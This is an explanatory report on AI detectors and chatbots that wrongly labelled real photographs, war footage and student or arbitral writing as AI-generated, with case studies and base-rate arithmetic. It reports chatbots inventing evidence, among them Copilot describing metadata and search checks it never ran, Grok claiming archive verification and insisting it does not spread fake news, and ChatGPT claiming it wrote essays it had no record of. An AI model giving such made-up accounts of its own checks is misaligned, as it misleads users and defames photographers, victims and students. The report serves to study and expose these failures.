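# Invented evidence when AI systems call real photographs and human writing fake

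## How AI detectors give reasons, and what counts as invented evidence

AI detectors are programs that judge whether generative AI produced a picture, video or piece of writing. Some also explain their verdicts, and when a verdict is wrong, the explanation can cite evidence that does not exist. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten real news photographs and asked whether they were real. OpenAI's GPT-5 called a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, claiming that a "thorough reverse search did not find this exact image" at Reuters or any other reputable outlet. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the Tow Center's account in the Columbia Journalism Review, explains that reputable outlets had published the picture.

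The verdict on the Gaza photo was a false accusation, or in statistical terms a false positive, because it called authentic content fake. Authentic content is made by a camera or a person, not generated by an AI model. Detectors that give reasons mostly point to artifacts, which are visible or measurable traces that supposedly show that a model generated the content, such as a sixth finger or a regular pattern in the pixel noise. GPT-5's missing search result concerned the photo's history rather than its pixels, so it was not an artifact. It was still confabulated evidence, which is a reason that is false, or that the content does not support, stated as if the system had observed it. A grounded claim, by contrast, is one that anybody can check against the content and find true.

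Neurologists and psychologists use "confabulation" to describe how some patients with damaged memories fill a gap with an invented recollection and believe it. People with sound memories do something similar. Fortune (2026) described an online crowd that found fault with a genuine Monet because it was labeled AI-generated. A liar, by contrast, knows the truth and means to hide it. CJR wrote that models "blatantly lied" about their methods, but the models' outputs aren't enough to establish that. One can show that a chatbot's evidence is false without settling whether the chatbot can know the truth or intend to hide it.

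### The kinds of detector

A score-only detector gives a label or a percentage and no reasons. Its developers collect real and generated images and train a neural network to tell them apart. For each image, the network computes a number p, its estimate of the probability that a model generated the image. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty of −log p for a generated image and −log(1 − p) for a real one, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the common baseline and reports that such classifiers are nearly perfect on images from the generator used in training but often fail on images from other generators.

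That penalty does not depend on why an image gets its score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EviDet* that labels constrain a network's output but not the basis for its decision, so the network may end up reacting to the file format or the subject of the picture. The user cannot see this happen. In October 2023, Israel's official account posted a photograph of what Israel said was a baby killed by Hamas, and a free detector named AI or Not labelled it AI-generated. 404 Media asked Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at UC Berkeley, about the photograph. He found no sign of AI, and he noted straight lines and consistent shadows that generators then seldom produced. The detector had given no reason for its verdict that he could rebut. Farid called such tools "black boxes that come up with an answer".

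Tools that give only a score also rate fake images as real. When pictures of Donald Trump kissing a woman on a golf course spread in late 2026, the detector ZeroGPT rated the image "93% real". Novak (2026) reported in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* that the pictures carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's image tools.

A watermark reader looks for such a mark, which the generating company put there on purpose. The best-known scheme is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI has also adopted. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, explains that a mark is a very strong sign that AI made or edited the file, but the absence of one means little. A different company's tool may have made the file, and as of July 2026 the reader inside Google's chatbot Gemini recognised only Google's own marks.

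Building a watermark reader into a chatbot has caused problems of its own. Schenk found that when a user uploaded a second file in a chat, Gemini kept returning the result for the first, so a real photo uploaded after a generated one was reported as watermarked. The result sounded like hard evidence about the photo but came from a different file. Google fixed the fault that month. In January The Intercept (2026) had already got contradictory readings from Gemini on the same doctored image. Then in October the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them disputed this, and Google updated the tool.

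None of these tools can describe what is wrong with a picture. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes conventional classifiers less trustworthy and less persuasive, and notes a turn to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. An explaining detector is one that gives reasons in words along with its verdict. *ForenX* (2025) is an example. Its designers observe that people spot fakes partly by content, such as an unnatural pose or light from two directions at once, which a vision-language model can describe.

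In systems of this type, one model writes the verdict and the reasons together. *ThinkFake* (2025) cites early research in which models asked directly to explain the artifacts often hallucinated, making statements with no basis in the image. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) therefore proposes training models to perceive artifacts before training them to explain them.

Other developers have a detector make the prediction and pass cues to a language model, which writes the explanation. The cues might be a map of the regions the detector attended to, an outline of a suspected edit, or hints in text. They give the language model some basis for its explanation, but Zhang and colleagues object that developers do not check whether the cues support the prediction or whether the language model uses them. The regions a detector attended to may not be what determined its prediction.

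A great many people also use general chatbots as detectors, although they weren't built for that purpose. On the social network X, users tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether the picture is real. When the Irish broadcaster RTÉ asked Grok how it checks images, Grok's reply listed "pattern recognition from training data, cross-references, and artifact spotting, not forensic lab tools", according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. That reply is itself generated text, so it is weak evidence of how Grok checks images.

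In 2025, most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test turned the photo into a verbal description and searched for that. One mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a true reverse image search, which matches the pixels. When a chatbot searches by description, "no match found" is almost no evidence that the picture never appeared in a newspaper.

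Chatbots also pass fakes as real, and this may well be the more common mistake. Full Fact (2026) began a trial in February 2026. The errors it lists include many AI-generated images accepted as genuine, but only one piece of real footage called AI-generated, which showed a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates.

### Wrong, false, unfaithful, irrelevant

A verdict can be wrong whatever reasons are given for it, and even if none are given. In March 2026 Grok repeatedly labelled a real photo of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) refuted that without needing to examine Grok's reasoning, by placing the scene on a particular street and matching its details to other images of the fire.

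A false reason is an untrue claim about the content or its history. The best-known case is Grok's statement that Benjamin Netanyahu's hand "clearly shows six fingers". BOOM quoted the statement, and Tuquero rejected it in PolitiFact's *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*. Some false reasons start from something real. Grok also placed an authentic video from Tehran in Italy, citing Italian tricolour flags along the road. Iran's flag is also green, white and red, so Grok may have misread real flags. A system can also give a false reason for a correct verdict, as when it rightly calls an image fake but names a flaw the image does not have. Counting correct verdicts cannot reveal this, so researchers use separate measures such as CHAIR, the share of the artifacts named in an explanation that human annotators did not find.

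An explanation is faithful if it names what the system actually based its decision on, whether or not it describes the picture accurately. Microsoft's Copilot gave the Tow Center an unfaithful explanation when asked about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar. Its answer described reading the file's metadata, running the image through three search engines and consulting US copyright records, and it concluded that one John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The uploaded screenshot contained no such metadata, and CJR describes the other checks as equally fictitious, so none of these steps can have led to the answer.

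Copilot's reasons were easy to catch because they were false as well as unfaithful. But a reason can be true of the image and still have played no part in the decision. For example, a detector might flag a photo because of its file format, while its explanation cites a shadow that really does look odd. Inspecting the photo more closely won't reveal this, so one has to intervene, for instance by suppressing the part of the image the explanation cites and checking whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues build this test into their detector's training.

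Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "evidence" for an artifact that a test has shown to support the detector's prediction. The distinction is useful, but a detector can depend heavily on something that has no bearing on authenticity, as did DIRE, an image detector that at first seemed robust. Xu and colleagues recount that the real images in its training data were JPEG files and the generated ones were PNG files, which lack JPEG's compression traces. DIRE had learned to rely heavily on this difference. If DIRE could have explained its decisions, "this image shows no JPEG compression" would have been a faithful account of why it called a picture fake, and quite possibly true of the picture. It would still have been a bad reason, because anyone can save an authentic photograph as a PNG.

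A true observation may prove much less than it seems to, or nothing at all. On 28 November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching a football game on television with his father. OpenAI's verification tool correctly found a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the background, and posted a version with those photos blocked out instead. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that the tool found no mark in that version. Khanna added, "And yes the vent is really like that," so somebody had presumably mistaken an odd-looking vent for an AI artifact too. According to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google had told Full Fact that a SynthID mark cannot show whether AI made an entire image or only changed an existing one.

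Garbled lettering, a familiar sign of generated images, can mislead in the same way. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a picture shared by the Scottish politician John Swinney that showed signs with nonsensical writing. Agency photos showed that the event took place and that the signs were legible. His party said it had edited the picture quickly to brighten a billboard, and did not directly answer whether it had used AI. Researchers classify edited photographs like these differently. Xu and colleagues exclude them from the category "fully AI-generated", whereas Zhang and colleagues put tampered images in a separate class. Users of commercial tools often have to guess how such images are classified.

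Ordinary blur is the simplest case and probably the most common. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast or unusual lighting can get a real image flagged, and that news pictures from war zones often have several of these. How much such a feature should count as evidence depends on how often it appears in fakes divided by how often it appears in authentic pictures. If 60% of the fakes on a platform are blurry and so are 60% of the authentic photographs, the ratio is 1, and the blur, however obvious, should not change anyone's opinion about whether a picture is fake.

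### How many accusations are false

By the same arithmetic, a detector that seems accurate can be wrong about more than half of the images it flags. Suppose 100 of 2,000 images are fake, so the base rate, meaning the share of fakes among all the images checked, is 5%. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real images. It flags 90 fakes and 95 of the 1,900 real images, so 95 of its 185 accusations are false.

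Written as odds, the calculation shows where the trouble comes from:

odds that a flagged image is fake = (100 / 1,900) × (0.90 / 0.05) = (1 / 19) × 18 = 18 / 19

The second factor describes the detector. When it calls an image fake, the odds that the image is fake rise 18-fold, which is strong evidence by most standards. The first factor describes the pile of images, where real images outnumber fakes by 19 to 1, so an image the detector calls fake is still slightly more likely to be real. With the same detector, changing the proportion of fakes in the pile can change this result enormously.

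| Fakes among 2,000 images | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (50%) | 900 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 (5%) | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| 20 (1%) | 18 | 99 | 85% |

The top row applies to a company that tests its detector on equal numbers of real and fake images. The mix of images that a newspaper's picture desk receives may be closer to the bottom row.

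The 5% rate of wrong flags is an assumption, and the real rate may be higher on hard material. Blachez and colleagues, who work for the news-rating company NewsGuard, ran 15 authentic photographs connected with the Iran war through five commercial detectors, and 10 of the 75 verdicts (13.33%) were wrong flags. The sample is small, and two of the tools produced no wrong flags while one produced six, so the average shouldn't be read as the rate for any one tool. But at that rate, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 253 real images instead of 95, and roughly three in four of its flags would be wrong.

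If the detector, at its original 5% false positive rate, also wrote out its reasons, 95 of its 185 explanations would describe signs of AI generation in pictures that weren't AI-generated. Each of those signs would either be missing from the picture or have another cause, such as compression.

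## Case reports: real photographs and video called fake

Grok's claim that Benjamin Netanyahu had six fingers started from a real but low-resolution still in which one of his hands seemed to have an extra finger. The still, which spread online, came from the Israeli prime minister's press briefing on 12 March 2026, his first since Israel and the United States had attacked Iran. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, explains that the natural bulge of the palm near the base of the little finger created the illusion.

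The sixth finger was therefore a misread feature, because the system mistook something that was in the picture for a sign of AI. An invented flaw doesn't correspond to anything in the content. Chatbots also produce invented histories, giving an authentic picture a false date, place or photographer. A chatbot that wrongly places a new photograph from Gaza in Yemen isn't calling it AI-generated, but the error still makes whoever posted the picture look like a liar.

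### The Netanyahu videos, March 2026

Rumours of Netanyahu's death were already going round before the briefing, and some users took the still as confirmation, reasoning that six fingers meant the video was AI and that an AI video meant he was dead. A Grok post on 13 March supported the claim about the fingers. It began "I checked the image", counted "thumb + index pointing up + four others visible" and called the result "a classic AI artifact". It added that searches turned up no matching original from the French channel BFM TV or any mainstream outlet.

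Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, reports that Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand throughout the speech. The full video is much better evidence than the still, because a bulge that looks like a finger in one blurry frame is unlikely to look like one in all the others.

Two days later Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café in the hills near Jerusalem, in which he ordered a coffee, joked about the rumours and held up both hands for the camera. NDTV (2026) quotes two replies in which Grok called the video a deepfake. In one, Grok told a user, "Yes, 100% sure—it's an advanced AI deepfake".

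Neither reply, as NDTV quotes them, named a visual flaw. Grok's reasons were that Netanyahu would hardly discuss classified operations in a public café, that "No real event like this exists or was reported anywhere", and that "The original post even flags it as unreleased AI tech". Netanyahu's own post didn't flag the video as AI; its Hebrew caption means roughly "They're saying I'm what? Watch". Grok was presumably citing a post by a doubter who had shared the clip, in which case its evidence was another user's suspicion.

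The visual objections came from users, who said that the coffee in the cup never moved, that a pocket seemed to jump, that coffee stains disappeared, and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Chowdhury attributes these oddities mainly to heavy video compression and notes that the stains disappeared across an obvious jump cut.

Several groups checked the café video independently. Tuquero found that the café had posted its own pictures of the visit, and that the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video matched a September 2025 video of the interior. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company that Hany Farid co-founded, analyzed the sound and images and found no sign of AI. BOOM also sent the video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence, which passed it to three independent expert teams. Their tools included detectors for lip movements, swapped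 faces, inconsistent pixels and unnatural motion, and none of the teams found significant evidence of manipulation. Some tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the stark contrast between the cup and the jacket behind it. They also thought a phone's portrait mode had probably blurred the background and smoothed the skin. They judged the video very likely authentic.

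The exception was an analysis of Netanyahu's videos by the Northwestern University computer scientists V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, who got mixed results. Tuquero doesn't report which tests suggested the videos were real and which suggested they were fake. The two researchers did establish that the date on the café's screen was in 2026, not 2024.

Detectors can give mixed results even when a video is real. If five detectors each have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a real video, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten detectors it is about 40%. Real detectors tend to share some weaknesses, which lowers these numbers, but anyone who runs many of them on authentic footage should expect an occasional false alarm. Here the café's photographs and the matching interior are much stronger evidence than the split among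 detectors.

Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts, still carried unfounded claims about the café video. When Netanyahu posted a third video, filmed outdoors, a note called it fake because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger in some frames. Chowdhury thinks a drop in frame rate or compression blur almost certainly caused this. On 17 March Netanyahu appeared with the US ambassador in another video and held up his hands again.

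Tuquero cites a count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. This count measures the rumour as a whole rather than Grok's part in it. It starts four days before Grok's post about the fingers and presumably includes people denying the claim.

### The boat strike, September 2025

On 2 September 2025, Donald Trump posted a video of a US military strike on a speedboat in the Caribbean and said the strike had killed 11 drug smugglers. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, responded on X that the video was AI-generated and offered an answer from Google's Gemini as proof.

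Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* includes a translation of the AI system's answer. According to the answer, the explosion looked like "a simplified animation, almost like a cartoon", the water looked "very stylized and unnatural", and the picture contained the text "UNCLASSIFIED" and a watermark of unknown origin. The Daily Beast (2025) quotes another reason, that the video contained "motion artifacts and a lack of realistic detail".

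Only posts by the minister, Ñáñez, record this exchange. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian translates his introduction to the answer as "What does Gemini say about this video?", which may or may not be what he typed into Gemini. The posts also leave unclear where Gemini's words stop. Gizmodo's list of Gemini's reasons ends with a demand that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, stop encouraging war, which must be the minister's own addition. Even in his version, Gemini's answer was more tentative than his claim. It described AI generation as "highly likely" and could not confirm which tools were used, while Ñáñez wrote that the video was "thus proven" to be AI.

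Grok gave similar reasons when X users asked about the footage. It cited "stylized explosions and unnatural water effects" but said it was uncertain without primary verification. Its reply also mentioned the Venezuelan claim that the video was fake, so Grok may have picked up the minister's posts, and its agreement with Gemini may not be independent corroboration. Grok also mentioned the lack of an official release by the Department of Defense. Gizmodo reports that the department posted a video of the strike on X that same Tuesday, though perhaps after Grok's reply.

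In the first independent check, Reuters (2025) ran the video through a manipulation detection tool, which found no evidence of manipulation. One negative result from one tool is only weak evidence that the video was real, and Reuters cautioned that verification was still under way.

Stronger evidence came from relatives and neighbours in the coastal town of San Juan de Unare, who confirmed to journalists from the Venezuelan outlet El Pitazo that 11 men had died when their speedboat was destroyed on 2 September, according to a later report in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. In December an admiral showed senior members of Congress a more complete recording of the strike. A news report archived by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in wars, describes that recording as far clearer and more zoomed-in than the grainy clip released in September. The Intercept's *Video of U.S. Military Killing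 Boat Strike Survivors Is Horrifying, Lawmakers Reveal* (2025) calls the clip that Trump posted an "edited video", but editing footage is very different from generating it.

The "UNCLASSIFIED" label was real but misread, since the US military routinely puts that marking on footage it releases. The cartoon-like explosion and the stylized water are harder to classify because they are impressions, which can't be checked the way a count of fingers can. Grainy footage of the sea may well look stylized. The explosion may also have been an unfamiliar kind, since according to a Reuters report in the Airwars archive, the attack began with a munition that burst in the air above the crew. "Unnatural" is too vague to be a good reason for calling the video fake, but that also makes it hard to refute, because no single frame could prove it wrong.

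Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, repeated on state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated, and said Washington was using it to manipulate public opinion. Meanwhile, families of the dead were posting names, photographs and tributes, and had to answer a claim that the victims were fictitious.

### The Gaza photographs, July and August 2025

In the Gaza cases, Grok found nothing wrong with the pictures themselves. On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana, a photographer for the Associated Press (AP), photographed a girl pleading for food in a crowd in Gaza City, and newspapers around the world put the picture on their front pages. Grok told users that the picture showed a girl from Iraq's Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group in August 2014.

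The details of this history changed from one reply to the next. *Fact check* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, quotes a reply that dated the photo to 10 August and put the girl on a truck. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, quotes another that gave the date as 11 August and named the photographer as Rodi Said of Reuters. A Facebook post that tagged Grok gave the date as 13 August and the place as a border crossing. Any one of these accounts would look like the result of an archive search, but because they disagree, they look much more like guesses.

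DW used a reverse image search to trace the picture to AP, which had a set of 11 photographs of the same food distribution and another shot of the girl from a different angle. Dirga, who writes for the Australian fact-checking service AAP FactCheck, also looked into Said's work. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age with similar features, but Dirga found no image that matched the one from Gaza. Grok's false history thus included a real photographer and a real event, so anyone who checked only whether Said had covered the Yazidis would have been more convinced by it.

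On 28 July, after other users had objected and attached context notes, Grok gave the right photographer, date and city, and wrote that it had verified them with "current AP archives and news sources". The next day it again identified the girl in the picture as Yazidi. The 28 July correction was accurate, but Grok's claim to have checked AP's archives may have been no more reliable than the earlier references to Reuters.

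Grok made a similar mistake under a post by US senator Bernie Sanders about starvation in Gaza. When a user asked, "What year are these images from?", Grok answered that they showed malnourished children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. According to AP's records, the mother and child in the picture are Naima Abu Ful and her two-year-old son Yazan, at their home in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp on 23 July 2025. DW found the same false claim in Grok's French replies.

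Chatbots from two companies wrongly placed a third photograph in Yemen. On 2 August Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, severely underweight, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, report that Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in October 2018. When challenged, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually admitted the error but repeated it the next day. When AFP tested Le Chat with the same photograph, it also answered Yemen, even though its developer, the French company Mistral, trains it partly on AFP articles.

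People used these answers against those who had published the pictures. Users filled the replies to Sanders with Grok's claim about Yemen. Others accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photo of Mariam Dawwas, of spreading disinformation. They also accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation over another of al-Qattaa's pictures, which Grok had dated to Yemen in 2016. DW found that many people cited Grok to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than described in reports from there.

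### Invented matches in 2026

A chatbot can also support an invented history by claiming that a new picture matches an old one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported that around 170 people had died, most of them children. A user asked Grok when and where a video from the scene was filmed, and added, "Be precise."

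*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) records Grok's replies about the video. Grok first placed it in Peshawar, Pakistan, at the scene of a Taliban attack on a school in December 2014. Asked for proof, it linked to an NBC broadcast that looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied, "Crowds, damaged building, smoke, debris, silver car—all match exactly." It told other users that the video came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later it told some of them, correctly, that the video was from Minab, and wrote that "It matches 100% with today's event." Grok had claimed an exact match for both a wrong city and the right one, so the claim did not help identify the location. The investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy established the location by matching the building to its coordinates in Minab.

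The false histories hurt news organisations as well. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* describes how users who relied on Grok accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and others of publishing a fake image of the school. Grok kept giving the same answer for hours and called the media reports a hoax. Journalists at the Spanish news agency EFE protested over a similar claim about their video, and their statement drew many offensive comments, according to a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026).

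When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the graves prepared for the Minab victims, some Iranian opposition accounts abroad labelled it AI-generated, according to Alimardani and Rigot's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026). ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) reports that Grok placed the graves in Jakarta. Gemini also gave the photo a false origin, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, which lists Turkey and Indonesia as the places the two chatbots named. Later verification confirmed that the photo was authentic.

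Grok identified a video of burning oil in Tehran as the 2017 Skirball Fire in Los Angeles. The road signs in the video were in Persian, which should have ruled out California. When asked to reconsider, RTÉ reports, Grok kept its answer and listed "edited Persian signs" among the things that matched, treating evidence against its answer as evidence for it. This is the clearest invented flaw in any of these cases, because the signs were real and only Grok's mistake about the location gave any reason to call them edited.

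In July 2026, the office of US Senator Mitch McConnell, who had spent weeks out of sight after a fall, released a photo of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife and a newspaper. Some users called it AI-generated, and others said it dated from 2023, when an earlier fall had put him in hospital. Grok agreed with the second group, calling the picture "the exact same one from his April 2023 recovery". It wrote that "Side-by-side details match perfectly" and listed the red gingham shirt, the pose, the smile, the blue chair and the lighting. Users also posted what they said were Google AI search results with the same claim.

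PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) found no copy of the photograph online or in 2023 coverage from before the day of its release, and so no earlier version for a side-by-side comparison. It did find pictures from May 2023 of McConnell at the Capitol wearing the same red shirt under a jacket, so a small part of the invented history was real, as in the Gaza case.

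Matthew Stamm, who researches image forensics at Drexel University, found no evidence of AI generation in the pixels, and Farid's team found none in the faces and lighting. Users had treated the blurry print of the newspaper in the photograph as a sign of AI, but Stamm said it was a normal effect of distance, angle and compression. He cautioned that there is no certain way to establish when someone took a photo that has circulated online, but the newspaper helps date this one. A media reporter at The Washington Post found the page consistent with the paper's sports section for 12 July 2026, the date of the release, which a photograph from 2023 could not have shown.

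### Suspicious users and the chatbots they consult

Chowdhury describes the Netanyahu affair as a feedback loop. In this account, people doubt a video, Grok and Community Notes confirm the doubt by misinterpreting glitches, and the doubters then cite the confirmation as proof.

The evidence that chatbots picked up false claims from users is fairly good. The claim about six fingers was circulating before Grok repeated it, and Grok's reply about the café video openly relied on somebody's post. In the Minab case, RTÉ cites the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, which found that misinformation on X appeared to have shaped Grok's answers. RTVE likewise reports that Grok accepted messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence or source.

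The Gaza cases are better evidence than the Netanyahu ones that false claims spread from chatbots to users. Many people doubted Netanyahu's videos for their own reasons. But the users who said that a photo from Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in 2014 were repeating a very specific falsehood, and Dirga found that they cited Grok as their source.

Those repetitions may then have influenced Grok's later answers, but this is less clear. Grok repeated the error after correcting itself, which would fit such a loop, since by then X was full of posts that repeated its mistake. But Le Chat made the same error about Mariam Dawwas, so a chatbot can wrongly answer "Yemen" without drawing on X's posts. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that correcting a chatbot in conversation doesn't change its training data, and it may well give the old answer again the next time.

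People also call real images fake without a chatbot's help. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled. The garbling was real but had nothing to do with AI, since market textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. He spent hours defending his existence. In another case, somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a real hospital photograph, and the doctored picture then circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims are AI-generated. The third leg really was AI-generated, but the man and his injury were real.

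Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies AI-generated media, told BOOM that people often start from a conclusion and look for evidence to fit it. When a fact-check refutes one piece, such as the six fingers, "they just move straight to the next so-called piece of evidence". A chatbot can supply more pieces on request, without sounding like one more suspicious stranger. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, thinks people turn to these tools because they see them as neutral arbiters.

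### What the cases leave out

These cases show that chatbots invent evidence against authentic pictures and that people act on it. They don't show how often this happens, because the people who collected them weren't sampling. Fact-checkers write about errors involving a prime minister or a photograph with millions of views, but they don't write about chatbots correctly calling holiday photos real. DW cites an estimate of 6.7 million daily users for Grok in 2025. If each of them asked about one authentic picture a day and Grok wrongly rejected one in 100,000, there would be 67 such errors daily. The cases in this section could therefore come from an error rate that low or from a much higher one.

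The selection may also exaggerate Grok's share of the problem. Grok answers publicly under the post in question, where journalists can find and save its replies. A conversation with Gemini or ChatGPT normally stays private unless the user publishes it, as the Venezuelan minister did. If a chatbot privately tells someone with no following that a family photo is fake, the case is unlikely to appear in a fact-check.

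Reports often omit the user's question too, which matters because ASL19 found that Grok's answers about the war changed with the question's wording and language. Dirga preserves one user's question about the girl in Gaza, "is this picture from 2014", which contains the wrong answer that Grok then gave. The question under Sanders's post contained no such hint, and Grok was still wrong. For the café video, NDTV quotes a reply that begins "Yes, 100% sure", which suggests that the user had asked Grok whether it was sure but doesn't show the exact wording. Full Fact (2026) avoided this problem in its trial by asking the chatbots the questions itself.

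Some reports also omit the AI system's reasons for calling an image fake. Full Fact's account of the Glasgow fire photo doesn't quote Grok naming any flaw in the image, so readers can't tell from it whether Grok misread the smoke, invented a defect or gave no reason.

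## Case reports: human writing called machine-written

Before Grok existed, teachers were already asking ChatGPT who had written their students' essays. On 15 May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught agricultural science at Texas A&M University–Commerce, emailed a class of graduating seniors to say he had copied their final assignments into ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 538*, he planned to give a zero or a temporary incomplete for any assignment that ChatGPT claimed was AI-generated. KETR, the local public radio station, reported in *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* that ChatGPT claimed to have written the papers itself.

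Some news coverage exaggerated what happened. Rolling Stone reported in its headline that the professor had flunked all his students, and a Vietnamese news site wrote that half the class couldn't graduate. Texas A&M University-Commerce replied in a statement that no students had failed the class or been kept from graduating because of the matter. Some students received a temporary grade of "X", for incomplete, while Mumm went through the assignments with them individually. By the time of the statement, the university considered several students cleared, one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment.

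The university has reasons to play down the scandal, but its statement is specific and more credible than the early headlines. What happened between Mumm and the students is less certain, because KETR relied on a Reddit user's account. The user wrote that Mumm at first rejected the students' protests, then reversed his position and apologised. The user also wrote that two other students had admitted using ChatGPT earlier in the semester. So Mumm may have had decent grounds for suspecting somebody, but ChatGPT's answers added no evidence.

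### Why a chatbot can't recognise its own writing

A language model generates a reply piece by piece from the current conversation and patterns learned in training. It normally has no record of what it has written for other people. A company could watermark the text or build a tool that searches stored outputs, but pasting an essay into an ordinary chat and asking "did you write this?" doesn't trigger a search or a watermark check.

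"I wrote this" is therefore confabulated evidence, since it reads like a memory but the chatbot has no memory of writing the text. This is true even for the student who really had used ChatGPT. If the chatbot said it wrote that student's essay, it was correct, but it still had no record of doing so.

An OpenAI help page, *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?*, called ChatGPT's answers to this question "random", with "no basis in fact". A later version, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, warns that ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether it wrote a text and may make up an answer, which is "not reliable evidence of authorship". The milder wording is probably more accurate. A model may well do a little better than chance, but only by guessing from the essay's style, as any other reader would.

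Mumm wasn't the only teacher to use ChatGPT as a detector. *Accused* (Gorichanaz, 2023) analysed 49 Reddit threads that college students had started after being accused of using AI. Of the 25 opening posts that named a detector, 15 named Turnitin, which many universities already used to find plagiarism, six named ChatGPT, and only four named GPTZero, a tool built to detect AI writing.

### Reasons on request

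By 2025 people were also submitting a chatbot's reasons to courts. After taking the game company Valve to arbitration, a man named LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to throw out the arbitrator's award on the ground that AI had written it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the argument. A law clerk had shown ChatGPT one paragraph of the award, about the game platform Roblox, and asked whether a human or an AI wrote it. ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation suggested AI.

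Teachers were correcting all four of those faults long before language models existed, so even if the paragraph has all of them, they are weak evidence about who wrote it.

LaPaglia's lawyers also had a better argument. They said the award contained uncited statements about Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from China that appeared nowhere in the hearing record. Anyone with the record can check that. Even if they were right, it wouldn't prove that AI was involved, because a human arbitrator can also include things he half remembers from the news.

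Valve answered that the only evidence of AI was a chatbot's opinion of one paragraph in a 27-page award. It added that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had recently been sanctioned for a brief full of AI-invented citations. In December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case because the amount in dispute didn't exceed the $75,000 threshold for federal jurisdiction. She didn't rule on who wrote the award or on what ChatGPT's opinion was worth.

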